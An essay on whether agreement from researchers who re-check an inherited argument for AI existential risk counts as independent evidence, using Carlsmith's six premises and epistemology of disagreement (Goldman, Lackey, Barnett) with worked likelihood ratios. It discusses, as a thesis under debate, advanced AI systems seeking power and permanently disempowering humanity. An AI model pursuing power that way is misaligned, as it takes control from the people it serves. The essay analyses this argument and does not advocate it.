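# Whether Re-deriving an Inherited AI Risk Argument Makes Agreement Independent

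## What do researchers inherit, and what do they do when they check it?

An author publishes an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently disempower or destroy humanity. Twenty readers examine its premises and accept it. An outsider with no time to study the argument hears twenty-one people endorse it and must decide whether to count this as one opinion, twenty-one, or something in between.

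This case resembles what happened in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers first met the argument in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the intellectual roots of the field's early work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, to both writers. Many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with shaping their decision to join the field, according to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

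The argument, or *AI catastrophe case*, has several versions. A *source* is a person or text that others learned the argument from. A *checker* is someone who learned it from a source, examined its premises and steps, and accepted or rejected it.

### The argument and its premises

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists ten arguments that AI threatens human survival, and warns in a footnote that the arguments often do not rest on independent evidence. The tenth is the argument from expert opinion. If the experts formed their views by reading the other nine, a reader who adds it to them may count the same reasoning twice.

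Carlsmith (2021) numbered the premises in his version of the argument, which makes it easier to check piece by piece. His report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers what may happen by 2070 with AI systems that have three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives; and they understand reasonably well what gaining and keeping power would do for them. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

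| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | What a checker has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | The pace of AI progress |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Whether valuable tasks need planning and strategic awareness, or narrower systems would do |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | How well developers can control a system's objectives, and what testing would reveal |
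| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, at a cost above $1 trillion | 65% | How companies and governments respond to early warnings and to competition |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | Whether people could contain and correct the systems in time |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The value of a future that humans do not control |

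The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he warned that his central figure had moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. So a checker who agrees with Carlsmith judges the premises likely enough, taken together, to make the risk serious, but need not expect a catastrophe.

Carlsmith is a source for other researchers, but he also checked an argument he had inherited. His opening footnote, on who shares the worry about AI, begins with Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and Bostrom's 2014 book, and his acknowledgements thank Yudkowsky for comments on a draft. He put less weight than some earlier writers on AI systems that rapidly improve themselves and on a single actor that comes to dominate the world. He kept what he regards as the core of the argument, that very capable agents with problematic objectives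 would have reasons to take power from people.

That core depends on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which most checkers also inherit. Roughly, the thesis holds that power and resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes it as the most common reason for thinking that a misaligned system might disempower humanity, and Bostrom as its most influential supporter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it as far as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad remarks that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares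 about other things too. He accepts that power is useful but concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the third and strongest claim.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets papers such as Thorstad's as showing that the thesis lacks support, not as refuting it, and grants that nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formal argument for it. Checking the AI catastrophe case is therefore unlike checking a proof, because the checker has to judge plausibility at the most important steps. A reader can go through all six premises with some care and never notice the slide from "power would be useful" to "the system would seize it".

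### Four ways of coming to agree

Some of the twenty readers may have *copied the conclusion*. A reader who does this repeats that the risk is serious, but could not name the premises Carlsmith doubted most and would have repeated the opposite conclusion just as readily if Carlsmith had reached it.

Others may have *trusted a source they had vetted*. They investigate the author rather than the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions and biases as the factors that determine how likely a person is to judge a question correctly. A reader could use this list to vet an author. Carlsmith provides relevant information by disclosing that selection for concern about AI had shaped his circle of friends and colleagues, and that he expected this to influence his thinking in ways he could not fully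 correct.

*Re-deriving* the argument means working through it as given and judging each premise and step oneself. Rohin Shah did this in the Alignment Newsletter when he assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises before looking at the ones Carlsmith gave, and arrived at 3%. But he took the six premises, their wording and their order from Carlsmith, and he would have had to think of any consideration Carlsmith had left out by himself.

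*Regenerating* the argument means producing it without having been given it. In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007) tests a belief by asking whether one could regenerate it after it was deleted from one's mind. He describes a listener who believes a physicist's statement that light is waves, but who would have expected nothing different from the world if the physicist had said that light is made of little curvy things. A listener who forgot the statement could recover it only by asking a physicist again. The test gets stricter as more is deleted. Yudkowsky thinks he could re-prove Pythagoras' theorem if he lost every proof of it. He is less sure that he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he had lost that too, and he leaves open whether he could reinvent the idea of proof.

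A thought can pass the 2007 test even if it came from someone else, as long as the person who holds it could also work it out alone. The test therefore measures understanding, and it is hard to tell whether someone has passed. In a comment under *Truly Part Of You*, a parent recalls solving a polynomial equation from scratch for a daughter and unexpectedly arriving at the standard quadratic result. The parent adds that there is no way to tell how much faint memories guided the work. A researcher who has read Bostrom and later reconstructs the AI catastrophe case without consulting him cannot tell how much memory helped either.

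In 2022 Yudkowsky set a harsher standard in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that to be a core researcher and his peer, a person must be able to write the list from scratch without prompting, and that reading it and agreeing is not enough. He said he had worked out the dangers unprompted, and he saw little hope of real progress from people who had waited for someone else's persuasive argument. He was also certain that some of his analysis was mistaken, and he held that finding the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list.

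Yudkowsky offers no evidence for that last claim, and it looks too strong. If it were right, people who only re-derive the argument would miss most of its flaws, and an outsider could learn very little from their acceptance. But referees find gaps in proofs they could not have devised, and a reader who would never have thought of instrumental convergence may still notice that "useful" does not imply "pursued at any cost". Yudkowsky was describing what it takes to do original research, and someone who falls well short of that can still be a competent checker.

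Regeneration is rare and hard to arrange. The forum post *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* raises the idea of having newcomers work out the field's ideas for themselves, but concedes that nobody teaches mathematics by explaining basic algebra and telling students to produce the rest. Once a text is famous, few people who care about its subject are still unfamiliar with its ideas. Most of the agreement an outsider meets will therefore have come by one of the other routes, and of these, re-deriving is the one whose value is disputed.

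### What an endorsement is worth

The value of an endorsement depends on how likely it was to come anyway. Suppose that someone wants to know whether the village shop is shut. It shuts one day in five, so the *odds* that it is shut, meaning the probability that it is shut divided by the probability that it is open, are 1 to 4. A neighbour who walked past reports that it is shut. Neighbours always notice when the shop is shut, but one time in ten they also report it shut when it is open. The *likelihood ratio* of the report is its probability if the shop is shut divided by its probability if the shop is open: 1 divided by 0.1, which is 10. To update, multiply:

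odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 10 = 10/4

That is a probability of about 71%. A report with a ratio of 1 would not change the odds, so it would provide no evidence.

A second neighbour now reports the same thing. If she walked past separately, and if neighbours' mistakes come from private inattention, her report also has a ratio of 10, and the odds rise to 100 to 4, or about 96%. The two reports are then *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the shop is open, learning what one neighbour said does not change the probability of what the other will say. We need that condition because accurate reports tend to match anyway, since both depend on whether the shop is open. If the second neighbour only repeats what the first told her, she would have said it whether or not the shop was shut, so her report has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at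 10 to 4.

Careful checkers also worry about a case in which both neighbours look for themselves. On one open day in ten, the shopkeeper leaves a window blind down, and everyone who passes thinks the shop is shut. The neighbours make no other mistakes, so if one reports an open shop as shut, the other will too. Her report again adds nothing, even though she didn't copy it.

If twenty readers' endorsements each had a likelihood ratio of only 2 and were conditionally independent, they would multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 2 to the power of 20, or a little over a million. If the readers were only repeating the claim, their endorsements would leave the odds unchanged. Re-deriving the argument rules out mere repetition, but an assumption that everyone in the field absorbed in training can still mislead each careful checker in the same way. Regenerating the argument doesn't guarantee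 independence either, because two authors who start from the same assumptions can make the same mistake.

An outsider can use these calculations to work out how much the agreement adds to the source's own word. A researcher who has examined the argument is asking instead what they are now justified in believing. They already have the reasons in view, so treating their own assent as extra evidence would count those reasons twice.

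Checking an argument can give someone a good reason to believe it without making their agreement useful evidence for others. A pupil who follows a proof of Pythagoras' theorem may believe the theorem because of the proof, but the pupil's agreement gives almost no further evidence to a bystander who already trusted the textbook. Someone can also check carefully and still end up with an unreasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and concludes that there is an intruder, though he has five pets and an old house that creaks. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is reasonable given what he already believes, but the resulting belief is unreasonable because he had too little reason to think there was an intruder. Similarly, a researcher who tests every step of the AI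 catastrophe case against background assumptions learned from the same books could make no mistakes in the checking and still end up with an unreasonable belief.

Researchers face the outsider's question about one another too. If disagreement from people who are just as likely to be right should lower a person's confidence, then agreement from them should probably raise it, as the same encyclopedia entry notes, provided that those people were more confident to begin with. The dispute is over how much it should rise when everyone learned the argument from one source, and much of the vocabulary for that dispute comes from the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Jennifer Lackey. One answer is that a common origin leaves the agreement dependent, however carefully each person checked. The other is that each person's own evaluation restores the weight of their agreement, because acceptance by someone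 who would have rejected a bad argument is evidence that this one is good.

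## When does a follower's agreement count as evidence?

Philosophers who study disagreement largely accept that a further opinion counts as evidence only to the extent that it is independent of those already counted. Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly both stated this principle in a 2010 volume, though they differ on how much people should adjust their beliefs when equally able thinkers disagree with them.

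Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, imagines a group of advisers who always agree with one another. If you respect the group and one member disagrees with you, you have a reason to reconsider. If you then learn that a second member disagrees too, you have no further reason, because you already knew that they always agree. If two advisers almost always agree, the second opinion should move you only a little. Elga uses this principle to answer the worry that people who give weight to disagreement must give way completely to a stubborn friend who keeps insisting that it will not rain tomorrow. Only the friend's first statement is new evidence, because anyone who knows the friend could have predicted the rest.

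Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". A handful of people who reach a belief separately may provide better evidence for it than millions who influenced one another. He remarks that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

Kelly also discusses a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who trained at Oxford. Nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted a distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on how the world is. Most of those who had studied at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly advises him to give much less weight to the number of philosophers on each side. Kelly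 doesn't claim that students who follow their teachers are unreliable. A student who defers to a teacher who judges arguments better will be right more often, but the student's belief then adds no evidence to the teacher's.

But Cohen's students did more than defer. By his account, their teachers' reasons impressed them, partly because of the teachers' personal presence. Kelly moves quickly from students who found the reasons persuasive to students who believe something because their teachers do. To tell whether this difference matters, we need a test for when a follower's agreement adds evidence.

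### Goldman's guru

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and considers the suggestion of counting how many other experts support each side. His counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs. If every reliable person's agreement carried some weight, each new follower would strengthen the guru's case, even though nobody has learned anything new about his claim.

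Goldman's proof compares the likelihood ratio of one person's belief with the likelihood ratio of two people's beliefs. Let H be the claim, G the fact that the guru believes it, and F the fact that the follower believes it. P(G | H) is the probability that the guru believes the claim if it is true. For the guru alone:

likelihood ratio = P(G | H) / P(G | not-H)

For the guru and the follower together, the rules of probability give:

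likelihood ratio = [P(G | H) / P(G | not-H)] × [P(F | G and H) / P(F | G and not-H)]

The second bracket is the follower's contribution: how often the follower agrees with the guru when the guru is right, divided by how often the follower agrees when the guru is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the bracket equals 1, and the two beliefs together provide exactly as much evidence as the guru's belief alone.

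This can happen even if the follower doesn't follow blindly. Goldman calls someone a *non-discriminating reflector* of another person if they are just as likely to follow that person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. The bracket is still 1 whether they follow it 80% of the time or 40%, as long as the percentage is the same for true and false opinions.

A follower's agreement adds no evidence if he rejects the same proportion of the guru's true and false claims, even though rejecting some of them may look like judgment. Suppose the guru considers 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and accepts 90 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the follower accepts 80% of each group, 72 true claims and 24 false ones remain, which is still 3 to 1. If he instead accepts 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones, 72 true claims and 12 false ones remain.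 The ratio is then 6 to 1, so his agreement doubles the weight of the evidence.

*Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) describes a follower who sometimes disagrees with the person he follows, but no more often when that person is wrong. Chad rolls a die before answering each question in a logic exam. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of the answer given by his neighbour Beth, who is good at logic. Otherwise he copies her answer. Chad will be right more often than wrong, and nobody can be sure in advance that he will agree with Beth. But someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

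An outsider who wants to count a follower's agreement therefore needs some reason to think that the follower would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Goldman doesn't think we can assume this by default, because people who work on the same subject very often share an influence, even if neither has influenced the other directly. He therefore rejects a proposal the philosopher John Pollock made to him, that when we know nothing about a connection between two experts, we may treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether the other will hold it. Goldman is willing to presume *partial* independence among scientists, whom we can expect to criticise one another's views.

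He also concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. If scientific creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a layperson to side with the creationists, partly because he assumes creationists depend more on their movement's opinion leaders.

### Agreeing after hearing the reasons

Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can provide additional evidence. In one, the second person reaches the belief without relying on the first at all, as when two eyewitnesses watch the same event or two laboratories run separate experiments. If one witness misperceives the event, the other may still see it correctly.

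The other way is the one that matters for people who inherited the AI catastrophe case. The second person hears the first person's reasons, thinks of objections the first person never considered, finds answers to them, and ends up agreeing. Goldman says such a person was "poised to avoid belief" even though the first person believed. So a checker's agreement can still be evidence even if the checker learned the argument from its author. A reader of Carlsmith's report would fit Goldman's description if they thought of an objection missing from the report, worked out why the objection fails, and then accepted his conclusion.

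Most checking is less ambitious than that, and many readers consider only the steps in front of them and the objections the author has already answered. Their agreement can still count as evidence if they would often notice a faulty inference. Goldman offers the original objections as an example of how a person might come to tell true claims from false ones, but his proof requires only that the person be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

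Thinking of original objections does not guarantee that a follower can discriminate between true and false claims either. Suppose a reader thinks of five new objections to every argument by a favourite author and always manages to answer them. The reader would also have answered them if the author had been wrong. Goldman infers that the second person is partly independent because they took a partly autonomous route, "rather than a causal route that guarantees agreement". But his own non-discriminating reflector is not guaranteed to agree, and their agreement still adds no evidence. An outsider who knows that a checker thought hard and might have disagreed also needs to know whether hard thinking on this subject leads people to reject false claims more often than true ones.

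Cohen's philosophers are a reason to doubt that examining an argument always makes a follower discriminating. Oxford and Harvard taught incompatible views, so at least one of them was wrong. Yet students at each mostly accepted what they heard, and on Cohen's account they did so because the reasons impressed them. Whichever university was wrong, its students seem to have accepted bad reasons about as readily as students elsewhere would accept good ones. If so, these trained philosophers were close to non-discriminating reflectors on this question, even though they had thought about the arguments. Cohen was reporting an impression of his generation rather than a survey, and some students may have chosen a university because they already liked its views. The case shows that people can examine reasons without discriminating between good and bad ones, but not how often they do, which probably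 varies by subject.

### Is choosing whom to follow a form of judgment?

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but holds that dependent opinions can add evidence. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts on each side.

According to Alves and Posselt's survey of the dispute in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the assumption is that the claim is no more probable once we learn that the follower believes it too. Coady points out that these probabilities measure how strongly it is rational to believe something on given evidence, and that they can change as evidence comes in. A follower's agreement may be evidence about the person followed. Suppose a meteorologist forecasts a cold day, and several sensible people believe the forecast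 because they know the meteorologist's track record. They may be poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. Someone who knows little about the meteorologist should become more confident that the day will be cold after learning that these people believe the forecast.

Coady is right about the example, as some invented numbers illustrate. An outsider thinks that a cold day is as likely as not, and that the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or hopeless (right 50% of the time). A forecast of cold therefore makes a cold day 70% likely. A neighbour who can recognise good forecasters, and believes only them, now says that she expects cold because of the forecast. Her agreement shows that the forecaster is good, which raises the probability to 90%, even though she knows nothing about the weather herself.

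But the neighbour is not a non-discriminating reflector. Good forecasters make more of the correct forecasts than hopeless ones do, so by following only good forecasters she agrees with correct forecasts more often than incorrect ones, about 64% compared with 17% in this example. Goldman's proof is about followers for whom those two percentages are equal. He derives the conclusion that they add nothing from this condition, rather than assuming it separately. Coady has shown that people who appear to follow uncritically may fail to meet the condition. This is a useful warning against dismissing followers, but it does not refute Goldman's proof.

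The example also shows that this kind of discernment can add only a little. More neighbours with the same ability would tell the outsider nothing new. No number of them could raise the probability above 90%, because a good forecaster is wrong one time in ten and they would all be wrong with him. An outsider who already knew that the forecaster was good would have put the probability at 90% before meeting any of them.

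Barnett's exam case separates Chad's opinion of Beth from the answer he copies from her. If Chad copies Beth after satisfying himself that she is good at logic, his favourable opinion of her is evidence that her answer is right. That opinion would be the same evidence if Chad had missed the exam, so once we know that he trusts her, his copying adds no further evidence.

Vetting also requires evidence about the expert. People can compare a meteorologist's forecasts with the weather every day. Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence about experts, because a prediction that only specialists can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. However, nobody can use the success of a prediction that AI will permanently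 disempower humanity to decide whom to trust beforehand. A reader could still examine an author's earlier and smaller predictions about AI, or how well the author answers critics. Goldman allows that it is a sign of greater expertise when an expert keeps rebutting an opponent's evidence and the opponent fails to rebut theirs, but he warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.

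A reader who trusts Bostrom only because his argument seemed convincing has not vetted him in this way. That trust rests on the reader's own judgment of the argument, which may be good or bad, so counting it as evidence in addition to the reader's agreement would count the same judgment twice.

### Critical followers and identical methods

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and argued that even an opinion resting completely on someone else's can count separately. Her argument concerns *epistemic peers*, people who are equally familiar with the evidence and equally able to assess it. It depends on a distinction between two ways of relying on a source. In *autonomous dependence*, as Barnett quotes her, a person assesses the source's reliability, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares what it tells them with what they already believe. In non-autonomous dependence, a person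 accepts whatever the source tells them, much as a very young child accepts what its parents say.

Alves and Posselt adapt one of Lackey's cases. A person with coeliac disease falls ill after eating a pizza, and two food analysts test a sample. Catarina finds traces of gluten and Daniel finds none. A third analyst, Abigail, was not there for the test, but she hears both explanations and sides with Catarina, whom she knows and trusts. Lackey would say that Abigail's opinion adds support to Catarina's, even though it rests on Catarina's word. Abigail would have rejected a result that clashed with what she knows about analysing food. She may also have good evidence of Catarina's competence, and she takes responsibility for the claim when she repeats it to others.

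Lackey agrees that Abigail would have added no support if she had merely parroted Catarina. Lackey explains this by saying that Abigail would not have formed her belief rationally, so she would not have been Catarina's peer and there would have been no reason to count her agreement. On this view, every follower who is a peer adds support, so no independence principle is needed to explain why some followers add none.

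Barnett replies that this depends on what makes two people equals. They are *rationality peers* if they are equally likely to form rational beliefs on the question, and *accuracy peers* if they are equally likely to form accurate ones. A student who regularly makes two errors that cancel out may do as well in mathematics exams as a student who solves the problems properly, in which case they are accuracy peers but not rationality peers. Similarly, someone who blindly copies Beth's logic answers is less rational than Beth but exactly as accurate. If accuracy is the standard, as it is in Elga's definition of a peer, the copier is Beth's peer, and we need the independence principle to explain why the copier's agreement adds no evidence to hers.

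Barnett concedes that this is not a strong objection to Lackey, who says openly that she means rationality. His stronger reply is a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements. Millions of other people use a different method, based on how the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, everyone has equally good evidence for the method they use, and nobody ever misapplies one. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male.

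Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. One of the methods has misclassified this chicken. Since the methods are equally reliable, there must be about as many chickens that only the head-movement method gets wrong as chickens that only the strut method gets wrong, and nothing indicates which kind this one is. So the millions of people who use the strut method together provide no more evidence than one of them would alone.

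A defender of Lackey could object that Dawn and the others are not peers in Lackey's sense, because they have evidence for different methods. Barnett answers that we can suppose they all know both methods and happen to use different ones on this occasion. We can also leave Dawn out and consider an onlooker who learns that one person has used the strut method and judged the chicken to be male. The onlooker should be 90% confident that it is male, and should be no more confident if millions of people use the same method and reach the same verdict.

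These people, like the neighbours misled by the shopkeeper's blind, need not have copied anyone. Their verdicts are still dependent, because anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted the others. Barnett bases his own account of dependence on this observation. Knowing who learned what from whom is therefore not enough to settle how many opinions to count.

The case is convincing, but in large part because it stipulates that nobody misapplies the method. If each person had a small chance of misreading the strut, agreement among several would make a slip less likely, and the onlooker could be more confident than after hearing from only one. That confidence could not rise above 90%, because the method's own errors would remain. Likewise, having more people check an argument guards against misread steps, but not against an assumption they all share.

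Goldman, Lackey and Barnett all think that a follower's agreement can add evidence if the follower is critical, but not if the follower merely repeats the claim. They describe the critical follower differently, however. Lackey calls this follower dependent because the belief rests on someone else's word. Goldman would call the follower partly independent if being critical makes them less likely to agree with a false claim. Barnett notes that Lackey's cases could be described in Goldman's way, though he sees a sense in which such a follower is still dependent.

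Lackey's and Goldman's conditions still differ, because Lackey's describe what a follower does and Goldman's concerns how well it works. Someone can assess a source, watch for reasons to doubt it and compare its claims with their existing beliefs, but do all of these badly. Comparing claims with existing beliefs is especially unreliable in a field with a few founding texts. If a researcher learned most of what they believe about advanced AI from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a new argument by either will tend to fit those beliefs whether or not it is sound. The researcher would be relying on the source autonomously, in Lackey's sense, but would do little to distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones.

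### Do people discount repeated sources?

An outsider can apply these principles only after asking where the opinions came from. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested in four experiments whether people take this into account. Participants were about equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it rested on several independent primary sources or on a single one. This held even immediately after they had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable, so unfamiliarity with the principle does not explain the result.

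Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, suggested more charitably that participants may have been unsure whether the supposedly independent sources really were independent. When the researchers made the independence clearer, people usually gave more weight to agreement among separate sources than to repetition of a single one. But endorsements of the AI catastrophe case seldom come with a clear account of how each person reached their view, and an outsider who hears twenty-one of them would need to find that out before deciding how much weight their agreement deserves.

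## How much is one person's check worth?

An outsider who learns how a reader came to agree must still decide how much that agreement is worth as evidence. Barnett approaches this through prediction. If an outsider who knows the first person's opinion could be certain of the second person's before hearing it, the two opinions together provide only as much evidence as the first alone. Barnett calls this *complete dependence*, and he calls his account *expectational* because it concerns what someone could reasonably expect in advance. Once Chad has handed in his exam paper, anyone can "predict" that he agrees with Beth, so the outsider must set aside what Chad wrote and consider only how he goes about answering.

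Dependence of this kind can arise without copying, as the chicken case showed, and it can be partial. Suppose Beth and Chad work alone, but their teacher explains some topics clearly and others badly. If we learn that Beth answered a question correctly, we should suspect that it was on a well-taught topic, and so be more confident that Chad answered it correctly too.

A person can also depend on a group. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn surveys the answers of three reliable friends who work separately and adopts the most common one. She may well be right more often than any of them, but an outsider who has already seen their three answers learns nothing from hers.

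A person can rely on someone else's judgment for one question and not for the next. Barnett imagines that Beth writes her confidence beside each answer and that it never exceeds 90%. Chad copies her answer when he sees 90% and works through the problem himself when he sees a lower number. His agreement adds nothing on the questions where Beth is surest, but it can add something on the others. A reader of Carlsmith's report who examined the premises Carlsmith doubted, but accepted the one he rated at 95% without checking it, would be checking selectively in the same way.

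### Double-checking an answer

Barnett varies the exam case to separate checking from blind copying. Blind copying makes agreement certain, so the agreement adds nothing. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then goes over her solution, but the outsider knows he never changes an answer when he does this. Barnett treats this just like blind copying. Even if Chad reads every line and is convinced, he would also have been convinced if Beth had been wrong.

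Barnett then supposes that Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake if Beth makes one. The outsider can no longer be sure that the answers will match, because Beth may make a mistake and Chad may correct it. If the answers do match, Chad's agreement is evidence that Beth was right.

Barnett doesn't calculate how strong this evidence is. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad corrects half her mistakes and never alters a correct answer. Out of twelve questions, Beth typically gets ten right, and Chad corrects one of her two mistakes. They agree on the other eleven answers, ten of which are right. An outsider who was 83% confident in Beth's answer should therefore be 91% confident after learning that Chad checked it and agreed.

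Chad's agreement would be worth more if he had worked alone and was also right five times in six. In 36 questions with two possible answers each, the two students would typically both be right on 25 and both be wrong on one. They would therefore be right on 25 of the 26 questions where they agreed, or about 96%, which is Barnett's figure.

The double-checking Chad agrees with Beth on eleven questions in twelve. The Chad who writes the opposite of her answer whenever he rolls a six agrees with her on only five in six. The die-roller's agreement is more surprising, but it is no evidence that Beth is right, while the double-checker's agreement doubles the odds that she is. How surprising an agreement is therefore doesn't determine its value as evidence, so Barnett defines full independence as conditional independence.

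### Would a bad argument have worked too?

Barnett takes the same approach to a case he calls "Moved by Argument", which is close to the situation of researchers who inherited the AI catastrophe argument. Beth comes up with an argument and Chad finds it convincing. Anna disagrees with both of them and has her own argument, but she hasn't tried it on anyone. All three are equally reliable on the subject.

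To decide how much Chad's agreement favours Beth's side, Barnett asks how likely Chad was to be persuaded by a good argument from Beth, and how likely by a bad one. In estimating these chances, the outsider can't use the fact that Chad did agree, but can use what is known about the two people, for instance that Beth is unusually charismatic or that Chad likes to contradict her. If Beth was sure to convince Chad however bad her argument was, the outsider should give her side no more weight than Anna's, but if Chad could well have rejected a bad argument, his agreement gives her side an advantage.

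Early in the twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported observing N-rays too, and the theory became widely accepted in France, although it was wrong. Dellsén, who recounts the episode in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, attributes the other reports to Blondlot's status. These physicists reported their own observations rather than just repeating his claim. But if they would have reported seeing the rays whether or not the rays existed, their reports provided no further evidence.

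Barnett doesn't turn the answers to his two questions into a formula, but they are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio. Call an argument *sound* if its premises and steps support its conclusion as well as its author claims, and *flawed* if they don't. A checker's *detection rate* is the probability that she rejects the argument if it is flawed. She may also reject some sound arguments by mistake. Then:

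likelihood ratio of agreement = (1 − rate of rejecting sound arguments) / (1 − detection rate)

The numerator is the probability that she accepts a sound argument, and the denominator is the probability that she accepts a flawed one. The ratio is above 1 only if she rejects flawed arguments more often than sound ones, which is Goldman's condition for a follower's agreement to count.

The table applies the formula to a source who is right five times in six, so the odds start at 5 to 1. The 83% and 96% are Barnett's figures, and the two in between come from the formula.

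| Who agrees with the source | Accepts a sound argument | Accepts a flawed argument | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who copies | 100% | 100% | 1 | 83% |
| A checker who rejects 10% of flawed and 2% of sound arguments | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | about 84.5% |
| A checker who catches half of all errors and never rejects a sound argument | 100% | 50% | 2 | 91% |
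| A fully independent person, as reliable as the source | 83% | 17% | 5 | 96% |

The checker who rejects 10% of flawed arguments is a real critic, but her agreement adds little more than one percentage point. A checker who never rejects a sound argument would have to catch 80% of flawed ones for her agreement to be worth as much as the independent person's.

Her rejection would matter far more than her acceptance, because she accepts nearly every argument. Suppose the source produces 500 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones, and she rejects ten of each. An argument she rejects is then as likely to be flawed as sound, so her rejection should reduce the outsider's confidence in it from 83% to 50%.

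These percentages describe the argument, but the outsider may care more about its conclusion. A flawed argument for a serious risk from AI can still have a true conclusion, because a different argument may support it. This differs from an exam question with two possible answers, where if one is wrong, the other must be right. Suppose the conclusion would be true 30% of the time even if the argument were flawed. The checker who catches half of all errors would then raise confidence in the argument from 83% to 91%, but confidence in the conclusion only from 88% to 94%.

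### Effort, sincerity and a readiness to reject

A checker's sincerity and effort matter in the formula only if they change how often the checker rejects flawed or sound arguments. If a reader spends a month honestly studying Carlsmith's report but would have accepted a flawed version just as readily, his agreement adds no evidence beyond Carlsmith's own word. Agreement from someone who only skims the report, hoping to find a mistake, adds a good deal if she seldom accepts bad arguments.

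Extra effort usually helps people find flaws, but it can also lead them to see flaws that aren't there. Suppose the checker who rejects 10% of flawed arguments works harder and now rejects 30% of them. If she still rejects only 2% of sound arguments, her agreement raises the outsider's confidence from 83% to 87.5%. If the extra scrutiny also makes her reject 20% of sound arguments, her agreement raises his confidence only to about 85%.

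How much a checker relies on the source also matters through its effect on these rates. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén distinguishes taking someone's word for a claim from evaluating the evidence or arguments that the person presents. He counts only taking someone's word as a loss of autonomy. By this standard, every researcher who re-derives an inherited argument and makes up their own mind about it is autonomous. So is Chad in the case where he goes over Beth's solution himself and never finds an error, as long as he does not simply take her word. Like Lackey's autonomous dependence, Dellsén's standard describes how a person reached a view but doesn't measure how often that route leads people to reject a flawed argument.

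Dellsén claims that, all else being equal, agreement among more autonomous experts is a more reliable guide to the truth. This is plausible, but "all else being equal" is a strong condition. People who influence one another less will generally agree less often. Their remaining agreement becomes better evidence if they only agree less on false claims, but the benefit may disappear if they also fail to agree on true claims that a colleague could have helped them see.

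Dellsén also describes how a doctor giving a second opinion may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her, even if she believes something else after taking that diagnosis into account. A checker can set aside an author's reputation in the same way. If she instead resolves each doubtful step in favour of an author she admires, her detection rate will fall.

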